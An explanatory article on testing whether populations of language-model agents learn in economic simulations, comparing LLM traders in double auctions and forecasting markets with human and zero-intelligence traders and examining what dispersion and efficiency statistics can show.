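# Testing whether populations of language-model agents learn in economic simulations

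## What would it mean for a population of language-model agents to learn?

An agent-based simulation is a computer model in which many separate programs, called agents, make their own decisions in a shared environment, and a researcher observes the results of their interaction. Economists have long used these simulations to study markets, mostly with agents that follow short written rules. In recent years, researchers have begun replacing the rules with large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. An LLM agent is a program in which an LLM reads a description of its situation and chooses actions, usually with access to a record of past events. A few of these agents, or a hundred, can trade with each other, set prices or run shops for weeks of simulated time.

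Prices, profits and strategies often change over such a run, but these changes don't by themselves show that the agents have learned. *Large Language Models Empowered Agent-based Modeling and Simulation* (Gao, Lan and colleagues, 2023), an early survey of the field, lists learning from previous experience and goal-directed behaviour among the abilities a realistic agent should have. A simulation can run with agents that have neither ability, and its prices may still move in a direction that looks like improvement.

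Adaptation is any change in behaviour that makes it better suited to the environment, whatever the cause. Learning from experience is narrower because the change in an agent's behaviour must be caused by past actions and outcomes, either its own or ones it observed. Most of the difficulty lies in showing that adaptation came from learning.

### One round of a simulation

Nearly all of these simulations run the same loop. A program describes the situation to each agent, the agents reply with actions, the market's code works out the result, and the program includes that result in the next description. *From Economic Agents to Agentic Economies* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a blueprint for building simulated economies, reduces the loop to two function calls. The first collects actions from all the agents, given the current state of the economy. The second computes the next state from those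 actions, with no further input from the agents. The prices in a simulation therefore depend on ordinary code as well as on the agents' actions.

The double auction shows the loop in detail. In this market, buyers post bids and sellers post asks, and a trade occurs when a bid is at least as high as an ask. Most large stock exchanges work this way. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026) recreates a laboratory version that the economist Vernon Smith ran with human traders and published in 1962. The market has 11 buyers and 11 sellers of an unnamed good. Each trader has a reservation price, which is the most a buyer can pay, or the least a seller can accept, without a loss. Among both buyers and sellers, these prices run from $0.75 to $3.25 in 25-cent steps.

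These numbers determine the competitive equilibrium, the price and quantity at which the amount buyers want equals the amount sellers offer. At $2.00, six buyers (those with reservation prices from $2.00 to $3.25) and six sellers (those from $0.75 to $2.00) can trade without a loss. At higher prices sellers outnumber buyers, and at lower prices buyers outnumber sellers. The six equilibrium trades realise total gains of $7.50, the most this market can yield. The buyer and seller at exactly $2.00 gain nothing from trading with each other, so the other five buyers and five sellers could realise the same total without them.

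No agent knows any of this. Its standing instructions give its role, the number of buyers and sellers, the trading rules and the number of rounds (five), and tell it to maximise profit. Each time its turn comes, the prompt adds:

- the history of all offers that anyone has posted, including the rejected ones
- the agent's own past actions and their outcomes
- the number of the current round
- the best bid and the best ask now standing
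- the agent's own reservation price

The agent may post an offer or decline to. Suppose the best bid is $1.90, the best ask is $2.10, and the program picks a buyer whose reservation price is $2.50. A bid of $2.10 or more trades immediately at $2.10, for a profit of 40 cents, and both traders leave the round. A bid of $2.00 becomes the new best bid. A bid of $1.85 fails, because every new offer must beat the standing one. The program then adds a line to the history and picks another trader at random, for up to 300 turns a round. The prompt forbids agents to trade at a loss, but the exchange's code does not prevent it.

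The model retains nothing between turns, so a buyer in round 4 can act on what happened in round 2 only if the program included it in the prompt.

### The forecasting market

In a forecasting market nobody trades. Participants predict a price that their own predictions help to determine. Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Spirits*, ran such a market with 15 different language models, copying a 2008 experiment in which Cars Hommes and colleagues had used human participants. Six participants play advisers to pension funds for 50 periods. A higher forecast leads a fund to buy more of a share, which pushes up the share's price:

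p_t = (average forecast of p_(t+1) + mean dividend) / (1 + r)

The mean dividend is 3 and r, the interest rate on a bank account, is 0.05. If everyone forecasts the same constant price p, and the forecast comes true, then 1.05p = p + 3, so p = 60. This is the fundamental price, the present value of all future dividends. The equation also makes forecasts nearly self-fulfilling. For example, an average forecast of 100 produces a price of 98.1, only slightly closer to 60.

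If all six participants expect the price to follow 60 + c × 1.05^t, for any positive number c, that path satisfies the equation just as a constant price of 60 does, and their forecasts are exactly right. Economists call this a rational bubble. The experiment rejects forecasts above 1,000, so the price cannot grow forever, but participants discover this limit only when they try to exceed it.

In period t, each agent forecasts the price for period t+1, having seen prices only up to t−1. The program uses the average of the six forecasts to compute the price for period t, then scores the forecasts agents made for that price in period t−1. A perfect forecast earns 1,300 points. The program subtracts (1300/49) × error² from that score, so an error of 1 earns 1,273 points and an error of 7 or more earns none.

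Each agent sees the realised prices, its own forecasts, its latest and total earnings, the mean dividend and the interest rate. It does not see the price equation, the number of other participants, or the others' forecasts and earnings. For the first two periods it also gets a hint that the price will probably lie between 0 and 100. By default the prompt includes the agent's last two replies, each with a written justification. Saxena and colleagues call the number of past replies included "memory" and also tested a memory of zero. Every prompt also has a table of past prices and forecasts, so an agent with zero memory can still read the whole price history.

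The payment rule rewards agents for predicting each other, even when they are wrong about the fundamental price. Suppose five participants keep forecasting 80 and the sixth keeps forecasting 60, the fundamental price. The price settles at about 75.9, the five earn about 848 points each per period, and the sixth earns nothing. Agents in a market that drifts away from 60 may therefore be getting better at their task, or at least may be in a position where they would do worse by returning to 60 alone.

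### Where change can occur

A language model's response to a text depends on its weights, the billions of numbers set during training. In both of these markets, the weights stay fixed for the whole run. If a model with fixed weights gets the same prompt twice, each possible reply has the same probability both times. Apart from random variation, an agent's behaviour can therefore change only when its prompt changes.

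An agent can change in several ways, and a population can also change without any individual agent changing. *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (2025) classifies the possibilities by which part changes (the model, its context, its tools or the system's architecture) and by whether the change happens while the agent is running or through further training. In economic simulations, five places where change can occur matter.

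The simplest place to keep past experience is the text in the agent's context. In both the double auction and the forecasting market, the agent reads a growing transcript.

Written memories and reflections come next. *But How Would AI Agents Run a Town's Economy?* (Regmi, Pudasaini and Pun, 2026) simulates a town where 100 agents earn wages, shop and run businesses on a map of a Nepalese lakeside district. Three of each agent's 19 possible actions concern memory: writing a note, searching old notes and reflecting. Each agent chooses what to record for itself to read later, so two agents with the same experiences could end up with different notes. But when Regmi and colleagues deleted the notes, they could detect no change in any outcome they measured.

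A person or program can also rewrite an agent's standing instructions. Han and colleagues cite Yingtao Tian's 2026 simulation of two competing sellers, in which a separate procedure repeatedly revises the sellers' shared strategic guidance based on market records. This improves the sellers' instructions without changing their models.

Replacing agents changes the population without changing any individual agent. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026) replaced bankrupt agents with new ones whose instructions were altered copies of successful agents' instructions. Average accuracy on arithmetic problems rose from 37% to 94%, although no agent had a memory or received feedback. Finally, retraining changes the model's weights.

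Han and colleagues sort economic simulations into six levels. Agents at level 1 follow fixed rules, and at level 2 they adjust those rules by numerical methods such as reinforcement learning. At level 3 the agents are language models that hold beliefs, recall their histories and revise their strategies, but their weights and skills stay fixed. At level 4 the agents have a learnable part that persists and changes during the simulation, which can be a growing library of strategies, rewritten guidance, or weights altered by fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples). At level 5 the rules of the economy evolve too, and at level 6 the simulation is corrected against incoming real data. By these criteria the double auction and the forecasting market belong at level 3.

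The distinction between levels 3 and 4 is useful for describing how agents are built, but it is a poor guide to whether anything has learned. A level 3 agent that reads its own losses in the transcript and bids differently as a result has learned from experience, in the sense given above. A level 4 agent might fill its strategy library with notes that never affect a decision. The distinction is also unclear in places, because Han and colleagues give level 3 agents memories but also count new memories among the things a level 4 agent acquires. A note that reads "undercut by one cent, then wait" could count as either a memory or a skill. In Pilgrim and colleagues' population, no agent has a learnable part, yet the population's instructions improve.

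The question hardly came up with older learning programs, because their learning rules were explicit. Exp3, a standard algorithm for repeated choices, uses a published formula to raise the probability of choosing options that have earned high rewards. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) contrasts such "explicit algorithmic update rules" with "deployment-induced LLM learning rules". Nobody has written down the rule for an LLM agent. If the agent has one, it comes from the model and the prompt together, and researchers have to infer it from the agent's behaviour.

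### Three claims of rising strength

We can write an agent's choice as a = f(g, x, h), where g is the goal in its instructions, x is its current conditions, and h is the record of past actions and outcomes that it can read. In a frozen model, f is fixed apart from random variation, so the useful question is which inputs affect the choice.

The weakest claim is that an agent's behaviour responds to present conditions, meaning that the agent would have acted differently if those conditions had been different. A thermostat meets this standard, and so does a seller who asks $2.09 because another seller is asking $2.10.

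Learning from experience also requires that an agent's action change when its record changes but its goal and present conditions stay the same. For example, two buyers might have the same reservation price of $2.50 and face the same standing offers in the same round. One has read that its low bids failed three rounds in a row, and the other has read that its low bids succeeded. If the first now bids higher because of what it read, it has learned something, even though its weights haven't changed.

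Goal-directed adaptation is an even stronger condition. The change must occur because it serves a goal, and a different goal would have led to a different change. A buyer told to trade as often as possible should draw a different lesson from three failed bids than a buyer told to maximise profit. Higher profit alone can't establish that a change was goal-directed, since a change can raise profit by accident. A later section covers the criteria.

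An agent can satisfy the middle claim without ever changing its method. Suppose it always forecasts the last price plus the last change. It forecasts 70 after prices of 60 and 65, and 90 after prices of 70 and 80. Its forecasts depend on past outcomes, so it meets the definition, but only in a weak sense. Most people who say that agents learned mean that experience led the agents to change their method.

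Saxena and colleagues report a case of the richer kind. In markets with only copies of itself, Google's Gemini-3-Flash forecast exactly 60 in every period. In a market with five copies of Qwen3-14B, a smaller model from Alibaba that tends to produce bubbles, it started at 60 and then switched to following the trend. The model and the instructions were the same in both markets, but the record of prices and earnings differed, which makes the middle claim plausible. The agent also earned more than its companions, averaging 535.5 points per period against their 387.9, which is consistent with the strongest claim but doesn't establish it. The goal in both markets was to forecast accurately, so the comparison doesn't show what the agent would have done with a different goal.

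Repeating a task with a readable history doesn't guarantee that agents will learn. *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (2025) reports repeated sealed-bid auctions among agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The average gap between actual and optimal bids, on a standardised scale, was 0.2523 in the first five rounds and 0.2524 in the last five. Some agents could have improved while others got worse, but the average gives no sign that the group got better at bidding.

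### What else could produce the change

Five other explanations compete with learning whenever a simulated market seems to improve.

The market's rules may do the work. In Struski and colleagues' auction every new offer must beat the standing one, so until a trade occurs the gap between bid and ask can only shrink, whoever is bidding. The forecasting market has a pull of its own. Subtracting 60 from both sides of the price equation gives

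p_t − 60 = (average forecast − 60) / 1.05

so the price always lands a little closer to 60 than the average forecast did. Imagine six agents that simply repeat the last price they saw. Starting from 100, their market would reach about 80 after 14 periods and 63.7 by period 50. The chart would show a steady approach to the fundamental price, and not one of the six would have changed its method or had any idea what the share was worth.

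A population changes by selection when some agents are removed or copied more than others, even if no individual agent changes. Pilgrim and colleagues built their market to show selection, but any simulation in which bankrupt firms disappear will have some selection, even if the researchers aren't looking for it.

Prior knowledge, rather than learning, may explain why agents behave well, a problem that hardly arose in older simulations. Language models are trained on economics textbooks, and dividing a dividend of 3 by an interest rate of 0.05 is a textbook exercise. Some were apparently trained on accounts of the experiment too, since Saxena and colleagues found Gemini-3-Flash referring to the price equation, which nobody had given it. Good behaviour in the first period is easy to attribute to training. But if something in the transcript prompts a model to use that knowledge only in period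 10, the result looks just like learning on a chart.

Trends such as lengthening transcripts, the approach of the final round, and changes in demand affect all the agents at once. In Regmi and colleagues' town, business revenue was 4.62 times higher when tourists arrived at 12 times the rate, while the agents repriced only about 0.3% of 3,981 menu items. If tourism increased that much halfway through a run, revenue would rise across the town and correlate with anything else that was increasing, such as the number of notes in the owners' memories.

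Results also vary by chance, because models sample their replies at random and the order of turns in the double auction is random. Saxena and colleagues ran one market 50 times with the same six different models, changing only the random seed. About half of the runs produced a price bubble, while 30% stayed calm throughout, mostly on or near the fundamental price. A single run could therefore have suggested that the agents were stable or that they were volatile. Adding agents to that run wouldn't solve the problem, since they all react to the same prices and their behaviour is correlated. Twenty-two traders in one market are much closer to one observation than to twenty-two, so the usual unit for statistical tests is the run, one complete simulation from one random seed. Struski and colleagues used ten runs for each model.

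## What do market-wide statistics measure?

Economists usually summarise a round of a double auction with three numbers: how far prices were from equilibrium, how many trades took place, and how much of the possible gain the traders realised. A researcher can compute all three from a list of completed trades and the traders' reservation prices, without knowing how the traders decided what to offer.

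The price measure comes from Smith (1962), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior*, who called it the coefficient of convergence. It is now usually written α and described as price dispersion. For a round with J trades at prices p_1 to p_J, and an equilibrium price P₀,

α = 100 × σ₀ / P₀, where σ₀ = √( Σ (p_j − P₀)² / J )

This is a standard deviation as a percentage of the equilibrium price, except that it takes deviations from the equilibrium price and not from the round's own average. In the market that Struski and colleagues recreated, where P₀ is $2.00, five trades at exactly $2.25 would have no scatter at all and would still give an α of 12.5. Two different errors feed into the number:

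σ₀² = (average price − P₀)² + (scatter of prices around their average)²

Trade volume is just the count of trades, which in this market should be six. Allocative efficiency compares the gains the traders realised with the largest gains possible:

E = Σ (v − c) / $7.50

Here v is the buyer's reservation price, c is the seller's, and the sum is over all trades in the round. The trade price cancels out because each extra cent the buyer pays goes to the seller.

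The $7.50 total gain from the six equilibrium trades is the sum of the six buyers' reservation prices ($15.75) minus the sum of the six sellers' ($8.25). The sixth trade, between the buyer and seller whose reservation prices are both $2.00, adds nothing to that total, so a market that misses it can still score 100% on efficiency. A seventh trade would bring in, at best, the $1.75 buyer and the $2.25 seller, lowering the total gain to $7.00 and efficiency to 93%.

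The measures can come apart completely. Here are four possible rounds in this market:

| Who trades, and at what price | Trades | α | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five highest-value buyers and five lowest-cost sellers, all at $2.00 | 5 | 0 | 100% |
| The same ten traders, all at $2.25 | 5 | 12.5 | 100% |
| Only the $2.25 buyer and the $1.75 seller, at $2.00 | 1 | 0 | 7% |
| Every buyer with the seller who has the same reservation price, at that price | 11 | 39.5 | 0% |

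Smith pointed out that all 22 traders could find a partner without breaking the rules and still gain nothing.

### How falling dispersion came to mean learning

In Smith's first test, which used this same market, human traders had α values of 11.8, 8.1, 5.2, 5.5 and 3.5 over five rounds. They made five trades in each of the first three rounds, seven in the fourth and six in the fifth. The fourth round included one buyer and one seller who would not have traded at equilibrium, and the prices Smith recorded imply an efficiency of 93%. In the fifth round, only the six buyers and six sellers who would trade at equilibrium did so, making efficiency 100%.

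That α reflects both how far the average price was from $2.00 and how widely prices were scattered around the average. In round 1, the average was $1.80, and the 20-cent shortfall accounts for about 70% of σ₀². The scatter was only about 12 cents. By round 3, the average had reached $2.02, but the scatter was still about 10 cents. So most of the early fall in α came from the average price rising to about $2.00, and little came from the traders agreeing more closely with each other.

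This can be read as learning because each round started afresh with the same cards. Supply and demand were the same in round 5 as in round 1, but by round 5 the traders had been through four earlier rounds. If the rules of the auction alone narrowed prices within a round, they should narrow them about as much in the first round as in the last. Smith went further and wrote that he could imagine a real market approaching equilibrium "only through some learning mechanism of this kind".

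He also looked for learning between rounds more directly, in three of his ten tests. For each round, he fitted a line that predicted the next price change from how far the last price was from balancing the market, then checked what change it predicted when the market was already in balance. In a settled market, that prediction should be zero. In one test, it went from a fall of 16 cents per trade in the first round to less than a cent in the third. In another, with the same cards and rules, it went from 34 cents to 15, then rose to 19. But this statistic uses the same price evidence as α and doesn't follow any individual trader.

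Smith used a tape recorder in the last two tests, so he could log the bids and offers that nobody accepted. In the test he charted, their range settled by about the eighth trade of the first round and then stayed roughly constant to the end, while the prices of completed trades kept converging. The traders kept making high offers and low bids, so if they learned something, it was probably which offers to accept. A list of trade prices isn't enough to distinguish this from other explanations.

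Later laboratory work has confirmed the pattern. *Competitive market behavior* (Ikica, 2023) reports convergence after a handful of rounds across 104 markets with more than 1,700 people. The explanation is less settled. According to *Social welfare and price discovery in double auction markets* (2026), many existing models make specific assumptions about how traders form their bids, and so explain convergence by the traders' sophistication rather than by the market mechanism. The next section examines whether traders who bid at random would produce the same numbers.

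### The same market with LLM agents

Jia and Yuan (2024), in *An Experimental Study of Competitive Market Behavior Through LLMs*, made an early attempt to repeat the test with 22 separate ChatGPT-4 sessions in place of the students. The coefficients of convergence over five rounds were 4.17, 20.00, 11.33, 11.83 and 2.67. They saw no trend and concluded that the models, unlike people, "lack the capacity to adapt across rounds".

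The result is now mainly of historical interest, and the conclusion was weakly supported even then. The average prices were $2.04, $2.20, $2.11, $2.12 and $2.02, and each coefficient almost exactly equals the number of cents between the average price and $2.00. Smith's formula is very unlikely to produce that pattern, so the two sets of figures probably aren't comparable. The market also began only 4 cents from equilibrium, which left little room for improvement.

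Jia and Yuan contrast a human trader, who moves a price estimate part of the way towards each observed price, with a model that computes its price as a fixed function of its inputs. But the model's inputs included earlier trades, and a fixed function of those trades can follow the human trader's rule exactly.

Struski and colleagues returned to the question in 2026 with three populations, each made up of copies of one model: OpenAI's GPT-5.4, its smaller sibling GPT-5.4 mini, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. These are the averages over ten runs of each, beside the human figures from 1962:

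| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **α** | | | | | |
| Human traders | 11.8 | 8.1 | 5.2 | 5.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 27.6 | 18.2 | 12.6 | 13.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 20.1 | 22.1 | 18.6 | 18.8 | 15.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.7 | 20.6 | 25.7 | 20.9 | 28.1 |
| **Efficiency** | | | | | |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.67 |
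| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.72 |
| **Trades** | | | | | |
| Human traders | 5 | 5 | 5 | 7 | 6 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 5.5 | 5.7 | 5.7 | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.6 | 3.8 | 3.0 | 2.2 | 3.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.4 | 4.6 | 3.9 | 3.3 | 4.1 |

No population converged fully. The smallest model came closest. Its α fell from 27.6 to 11.7 and its average price fell from $2.33 to $2.13, but it finished about where the human group had started. Struski and colleagues found this surprising, and they caution that they didn't design the experiment to test the effect of model size.

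The mean price can match the equilibrium even when individual prices don't, because prices that are too high in some trades and too low in others cancel out. In GPT-5.4's first round, the mean price was exactly $2.00, the equilibrium, but α was 20.1 and fewer than three trades took place per run. GPT-5.4's inefficiency came mostly from missing trades rather than bad ones. In round 5, its average trade realised about $1.44, close to the $1.50 average of the five best possible trades, but only 3.5 trades took place per run. GPT-5.4 mini averaged more than six trades in round 5 and still lost 9% of the possible gains, so in at least some runs traders who should have stayed out must have taken part.

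The published averages don't include a measure of how much the ten runs differed, so small changes, such as mini's rise from 12.6 to 13.6, may be due to chance. The human column is also less reliable than it looks because it describes only one group. Smith's last two tests used identical cards and rules with different people, and after three rounds α was 13.2 in one group and 2.2 in the other.

### Why a market can fail to converge while its agents learn

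The agents' bidding explains much of the table. In all three populations, the vast majority of improvements to a standing offer were one cent, the smallest step that most agents considered worth making. An agent that moves by one cent keeps as much potential profit as possible, but it risks another agent undercutting it or the round ending before it trades.

Suppose the first bid is $1.00 and the first ask is $3.00. Closing that gap a cent at a time takes about 200 successful offers, or two-thirds of the 300 turns in a round, before anyone trades. It would take more turns in practice because the program picks agents at random, and some of them can't improve on the standing offers. For example, a buyer whose reservation price is $1.25 can do nothing useful once the standing bid is higher than that.

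An agent can end the wait by accepting the standing offer on the other side. The models differed widely in how readily they did so:

- Gemini 3.1 Pro agents accepted when the gap between the best bid and best ask was about 50 cents on average.
- GPT-5.4 agents mostly waited until the gap was close to zero.
- GPT-5.4 mini's buyers accepted at a gap of around 25 cents, while its sellers mostly waited for the gap to close.

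Struski and colleagues note that GPT-5.4 agents made few trades because they were reluctant to trade. They concede that a higher cap on turns could have produced more trades, but argue that speed matters in itself because a market is inefficient until it settles. That is a fair judgement of the market, but it doesn't show whether the agents learn. An agent might revise its view of the right price after every round and still run out of turns before acting on it.

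Mini's buyers and sellers also behaved differently. Over 90% of the sellers' improvements lowered the price by one cent, while nearly 40% of the buyers' improvements raised it by more than 25 cents. Buyers often posted no order, and sellers submitted about three times as many orders. Supply and demand are symmetric in this market, so the difference must come from the model or the wording of the prompts. A market-wide α combines the behaviour of both sides into one figure.

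The first offer in a round also affected prices. It varied widely, whichever side made it, and the other side's opening offers then clustered around it. The effect was extreme with GPT-5.4, where agents on the second side opened at exactly their own reservation price in all but one case, leaving themselves no profit if someone accepted. An arbitrary first offer could therefore move a round's prices up or down and increase α, regardless of what the agents had learned from earlier rounds.

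Smith's procedure differed on several of these points, so his human results are harder to use as a benchmark, even though the reservation prices were the same. His traders could call out any price within their limits, whether or not it improved on the last one. He closed a round only when offers had stopped leading to trades, after one or two calls for final bids. He also told his traders to prefer trading at their reservation price, for no profit, to not trading. The LLM agents were told only to maximise profit, with no guidance on how to weigh a better price against the risk of not trading.

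The closing rule may matter a lot. Jia and Yuan, using a much older model than GPT-5.4, gave their agents up to three final calls and saw five or six trades in every round. The matching rules also differed, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the closing rule.

Incentives can also keep a market from reaching equilibrium even when the traders are able to learn. In Smith's fourth test, every seller had the same reservation price, $3.10, which was also the equilibrium price, so a sale at equilibrium earned a seller nothing. Prices levelled off about 20 cents above that price, and α stayed at 7.6. When he repeated the design with real money, including a payment for each trade, which he put at five cents, the market was in equilibrium by the second round, and every trade in the third was at $3.10.

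His eighth test is even harder to reconcile with the view that learning means a falling α. Only sellers could announce prices, and in the first round five buyers paid between $2.69 and $2.80, then saw others buy the same good for as little as $2.00. The equilibrium price was $2.25. According to Smith, the buyers who had overpaid refused high offers from then on, and because sellers were competing for them, prices stayed below equilibrium. α rose from 2.9 in the second round to 7.4 in the third. If Smith's explanation is right, the buyers learned from experience, and their learning moved the market further from equilibrium.

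Five rounds also give an agent very little to learn from. Each agent can trade at most once a round, and in a GPT-5.4 market that made three trades, 16 of the 22 agents had no trades of their own to learn from. Human experiments often run longer. *Feedback effects in the experimental double auction with private information* (Ikica, 2019) lists ten rounds as the regular session length and 50 as the long one. Struski and colleagues leave open whether a longer simulation would bring their markets closer to equilibrium.

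Gemini 3.1 Pro's results show that the direction of a trend is weak evidence of whether agents are learning. Its agents made fewer trades each round until the last, dropping from 5.4 to 3.3, and efficiency fell from 0.83 to 0.58 before partly recovering. Only the prompt changes from round to round, so any decline beyond chance came from the growing record of past offers or from the round number. The agents may have read that record and decided to hold out for better prices. That would be learning from experience, even though it could leave the whole market worse off. They may equally have handled a longer prompt badly. Both explanations would produce the same falling efficiency and trendless α.

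## Could a market reach the same numbers if no agent learned?

The most direct way to test how much a market's performance depends on learning is to fill it with traders that cannot learn. Gode and Sunder (1993) did this in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, using programs that make random offers and remember nothing. They concluded that the efficiency of a double auction comes largely from its structure, "independent of traders' motivation, intelligence, or learning".

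### Two kinds of random trader

*Agent-Based Models and Human Subject Experiments* (Duffy, 2006) describes the procedure. Six buyers and six sellers each have one or more units to trade, with a reservation price for each unit. In the unconstrained version, every bid and ask is a random number between 0 and 200, with all values equally likely, so a buyer whose unit is worth 90 may bid 170 and lose up to 80. In the constrained version, a buyer bids at random between 0 and its reservation price, and a seller asks a random price between its reservation price and 200, so neither can lose money.

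The two versions are otherwise identical. After each trade, the exchange cancels all other offers. Each period lasts 30 seconds, and supply and demand then reset. Business students traded under the same rules in four-minute periods. Gode and Sunder set up five markets with different reservation prices and ran each one separately with each of the three kinds of trader. Average efficiency was 78.3% for the unconstrained programs, 98.7% for the constrained ones and 97.6% for the students.

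Constrained random traders do well because those with the most to gain have the best chance of trading early. In the market that Struski and colleagues used, a random bid from the $3.25 buyer would exceed $2.00 about 38% of the time, compared with 11% for the $2.25 buyer and 0% for the $1.75 buyer.

Prices also approach equilibrium as these traders leave. *On the Behavioral Foundations of the Law of Supply and Demand* (Brewer, Huang and colleagues, 1999) gives an example with an equilibrium price between 55 and 60. The first trade matches a buyer with a reservation price of 140 and a seller with one of 30, so its price can be anywhere from 30 to 140. If trading continues in order of potential gain, the sixth and last trade matches a buyer at 65 with a seller at 55, so its price must be between 55 and 65. Random traders follow this order only loosely, but in 1,000 simulated periods their final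 prices were still much closer to equilibrium than their first ones.

The random traders lose efficiency when a trader with less to gain trades first. Gode and Sunder (2003), in *Double Auction Dynamics*, describe a seller with a cost of $7 and two buyers who value the good at $19 and $13. A sale to the second buyer produces a gain of $6, out of a possible $12. Suppose the seller's ask stands at $10 and each buyer is equally likely to move next. A random bid has a 47% chance of reaching $10 if it comes from the first buyer and a 23% chance if it comes from the second. The first buyer therefore gets the good about two times in three, and expected efficiency is 84%.

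An observation is evidence of learning only to the extent that it is more likely if agents learn than if they don't. In Gode and Sunder's markets, high efficiency was about equally likely either way, so we can infer almost nothing from it about whether the traders learned.

### How far the objections reach

Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject the 1993 conclusions about both efficiency and prices. On efficiency, they dispute Gode and Sunder's description of the no-loss constraint as a budget constraint and a form of market discipline. A market can reasonably stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. But if she has $4 and the good is worth only $2.50 to her, no market can stop her from bidding more than $2.50, since its organisers don't know what the good is worth to her. If she never bids above $2.50, that limit is part of her own behaviour.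 Economists call this refusal to make trades that would leave her worse off individual rationality.

The constraint accounts for the whole gap between 78.3% and 98.7%, so Gjerstad and Shachat seem right that the auction's rules don't produce the high efficiency by themselves. They also cite Hurwicz, Radner and Reiter, who proved in 1975 that random proposals lead to an efficient allocation under weak conditions, provided that nobody proposes a trade that would hurt them. Gode and Sunder reply, in effect, that many market outcomes can be interpreted either as the market rejecting invalid bids or as traders submitting only valid ones.

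The outcome of this argument matters little for the question of learning. Refusing to trade at a loss is sensible, but a trader can do it from the first turn and never change. If LLM agents whose prompt forbids trading at a loss reach high efficiency, they may only have followed that instruction.

The objection about prices matters more. Gjerstad and Shachat compared the standard deviation of trade prices within a period across three populations. The median was 8.53 for constrained random traders, 1.70 for people who had already traded for at least five periods, and 1.74 for programs with a simple form of learning. These programs use past offers to estimate how likely each price is to succeed, then choose the price with the highest expected profit. Random traders' prices narrow during each period but scatter again at the start of the next. Gode and Sunder called this narrowing convergence,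 but Gjerstad and Shachat use the word only for prices that settle near one level and stay there, as they did among Smith's human traders.

The efficiency result also depends on the rule in Gode and Sunder's exchange that cleared all standing offers after each trade, which gave traders who hadn't yet traded new random draws. LiCalzi, Milone and Pellizzari (2011), in *Allocative Efficiency and Traders’ Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior*, tested this by running markets of about 100 buyers and 100 sellers 500 times with the rule and 500 times without it. Without the rule, each trader made only one offer, and mean efficiency fell from 0.910 to 0.497. Every run without the rule was less efficient than every run with it.

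These figures put the language models' efficiencies in context, though the markets differ:

| Traders | Market | Average efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Random, unconstrained | Gode and Sunder | 78.3% |
| Random, constrained | Gode and Sunder | 98.7% |
| Business students | Gode and Sunder | 97.6% |
| Random, constrained, repeated offers | LiCalzi and colleagues | 91.0% |
| Random, constrained, one offer each | LiCalzi and colleagues | 49.7% |
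| GPT-5.4 mini, round 5 | Struski and colleagues | 91% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, round 5 | Struski and colleagues | 72% |
| GPT-5.4, round 5 | Struski and colleagues | 67% |

The markets in the table differ in both reservation prices and stopping rules, so the table can't show whether the best LLM population traded worse than random programs. In Struski and colleagues' market, the 11 buyers' reservation prices add up to $22, and so do the 11 sellers'. Unconstrained random traders would therefore have an efficiency of exactly 0% if they had time to complete every possible trade, whoever traded with whom. Such traders averaged 78.3% in Gode and Sunder's markets. A fair comparison would run random traders in Struski and colleagues' code, with the same reservation prices and 300-turn limit.

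### Where random traders miss the price

Random traders produce an average price close to equilibrium only in certain markets. The computer scientists Dave Cliff and Janet Bruten showed this in *Zero is Not Enough*, and Cliff explains why in his lecture slides, *Market-Based Systems* (2008). A trade happens only when a random bid is at least as high as a random ask, so the chance of each trade price depends on how the ranges of bids and asks overlap. When supply and demand are mirror images, trade prices spread evenly around equilibrium and their average is close to it. Otherwise, the average differs from equilibrium by a predictable amount.

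Struski and colleagues' market is symmetric. If offers are random and limited to between $0 and $4.00, every buyer has a mirror-image seller, so the expected average price is $2.00. The average of exactly $2.00 in GPT-5.4's first round is therefore not evidence that its agents had worked out the equilibrium.

Unlike the symmetric market, Smith's fourth test distinguishes people from random traders. Every seller's reservation price was the equilibrium price, $3.10, so constrained random sellers could never ask for less, and their trade prices would scatter above it in every round. Smith's paid traders ended up trading at exactly $3.10, which random traders would be very unlikely to do.

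Cliff and Bruten then asked how little a trader would have to learn to find the equilibrium in such markets. Their answer was zero-intelligence-plus, or ZIP. Each ZIP trader has a profit margin μ, which it adjusts as it watches the market. If λ is its reservation price, it quotes

p(t) = λ × (1 + μ(t))

A seller's margin is zero or positive, and a buyer's is zero or negative. The trader compares its price with a target τ, which is the latest quote in the market with some random variation, and moves part of the way towards it:

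Δ(t) = β × (τ(t) − p(t))

μ(t+1) = (p(t) + Δ(t)) / λ − 1

Here β is the learning rate. Suppose a seller with a reservation price of $1.50 has a margin of 20%, so it asks $1.80. Someone trades at $2.00, and the seller's target becomes $2.02. With β at 0.3, the seller raises its price by 6.6 cents, to about $1.87, and its margin becomes 24%. The full version smooths these adjustments by replacing Δ with a running average, Γ(t+1) = γΓ(t) + (1 − γ)Δ(t), where γ sets the weight of past adjustments.

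Traders adjust their margins by simple rules. A seller raises its margin after any trade at or above its own price. A seller still waiting to trade lowers its margin when a buyer's bid succeeds, or another seller's ask fails, at or below the waiting seller's price. Buyers follow the mirror image of these rules.

ZIP traders learn from experience in the sense used here, since past outcomes change their margin, which changes their next offer. According to Duffy, they also reach equilibrium more reliably than random traders do in asymmetric markets. So a price that settles at equilibrium in an asymmetric market is fairly good evidence of learning, but that learning can consist of adjusting a single number, the margin.

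### Telling learners from random traders

Other researchers have built markets that random traders handle badly. Brewer and colleagues kept good trades from running out. Whenever a buyer or seller used a reservation price, the program immediately passed it to another participant on the same side, so supply and demand stayed constant. Prices still converged to equilibrium when people traded, but showed no tendency to do so with random traders.

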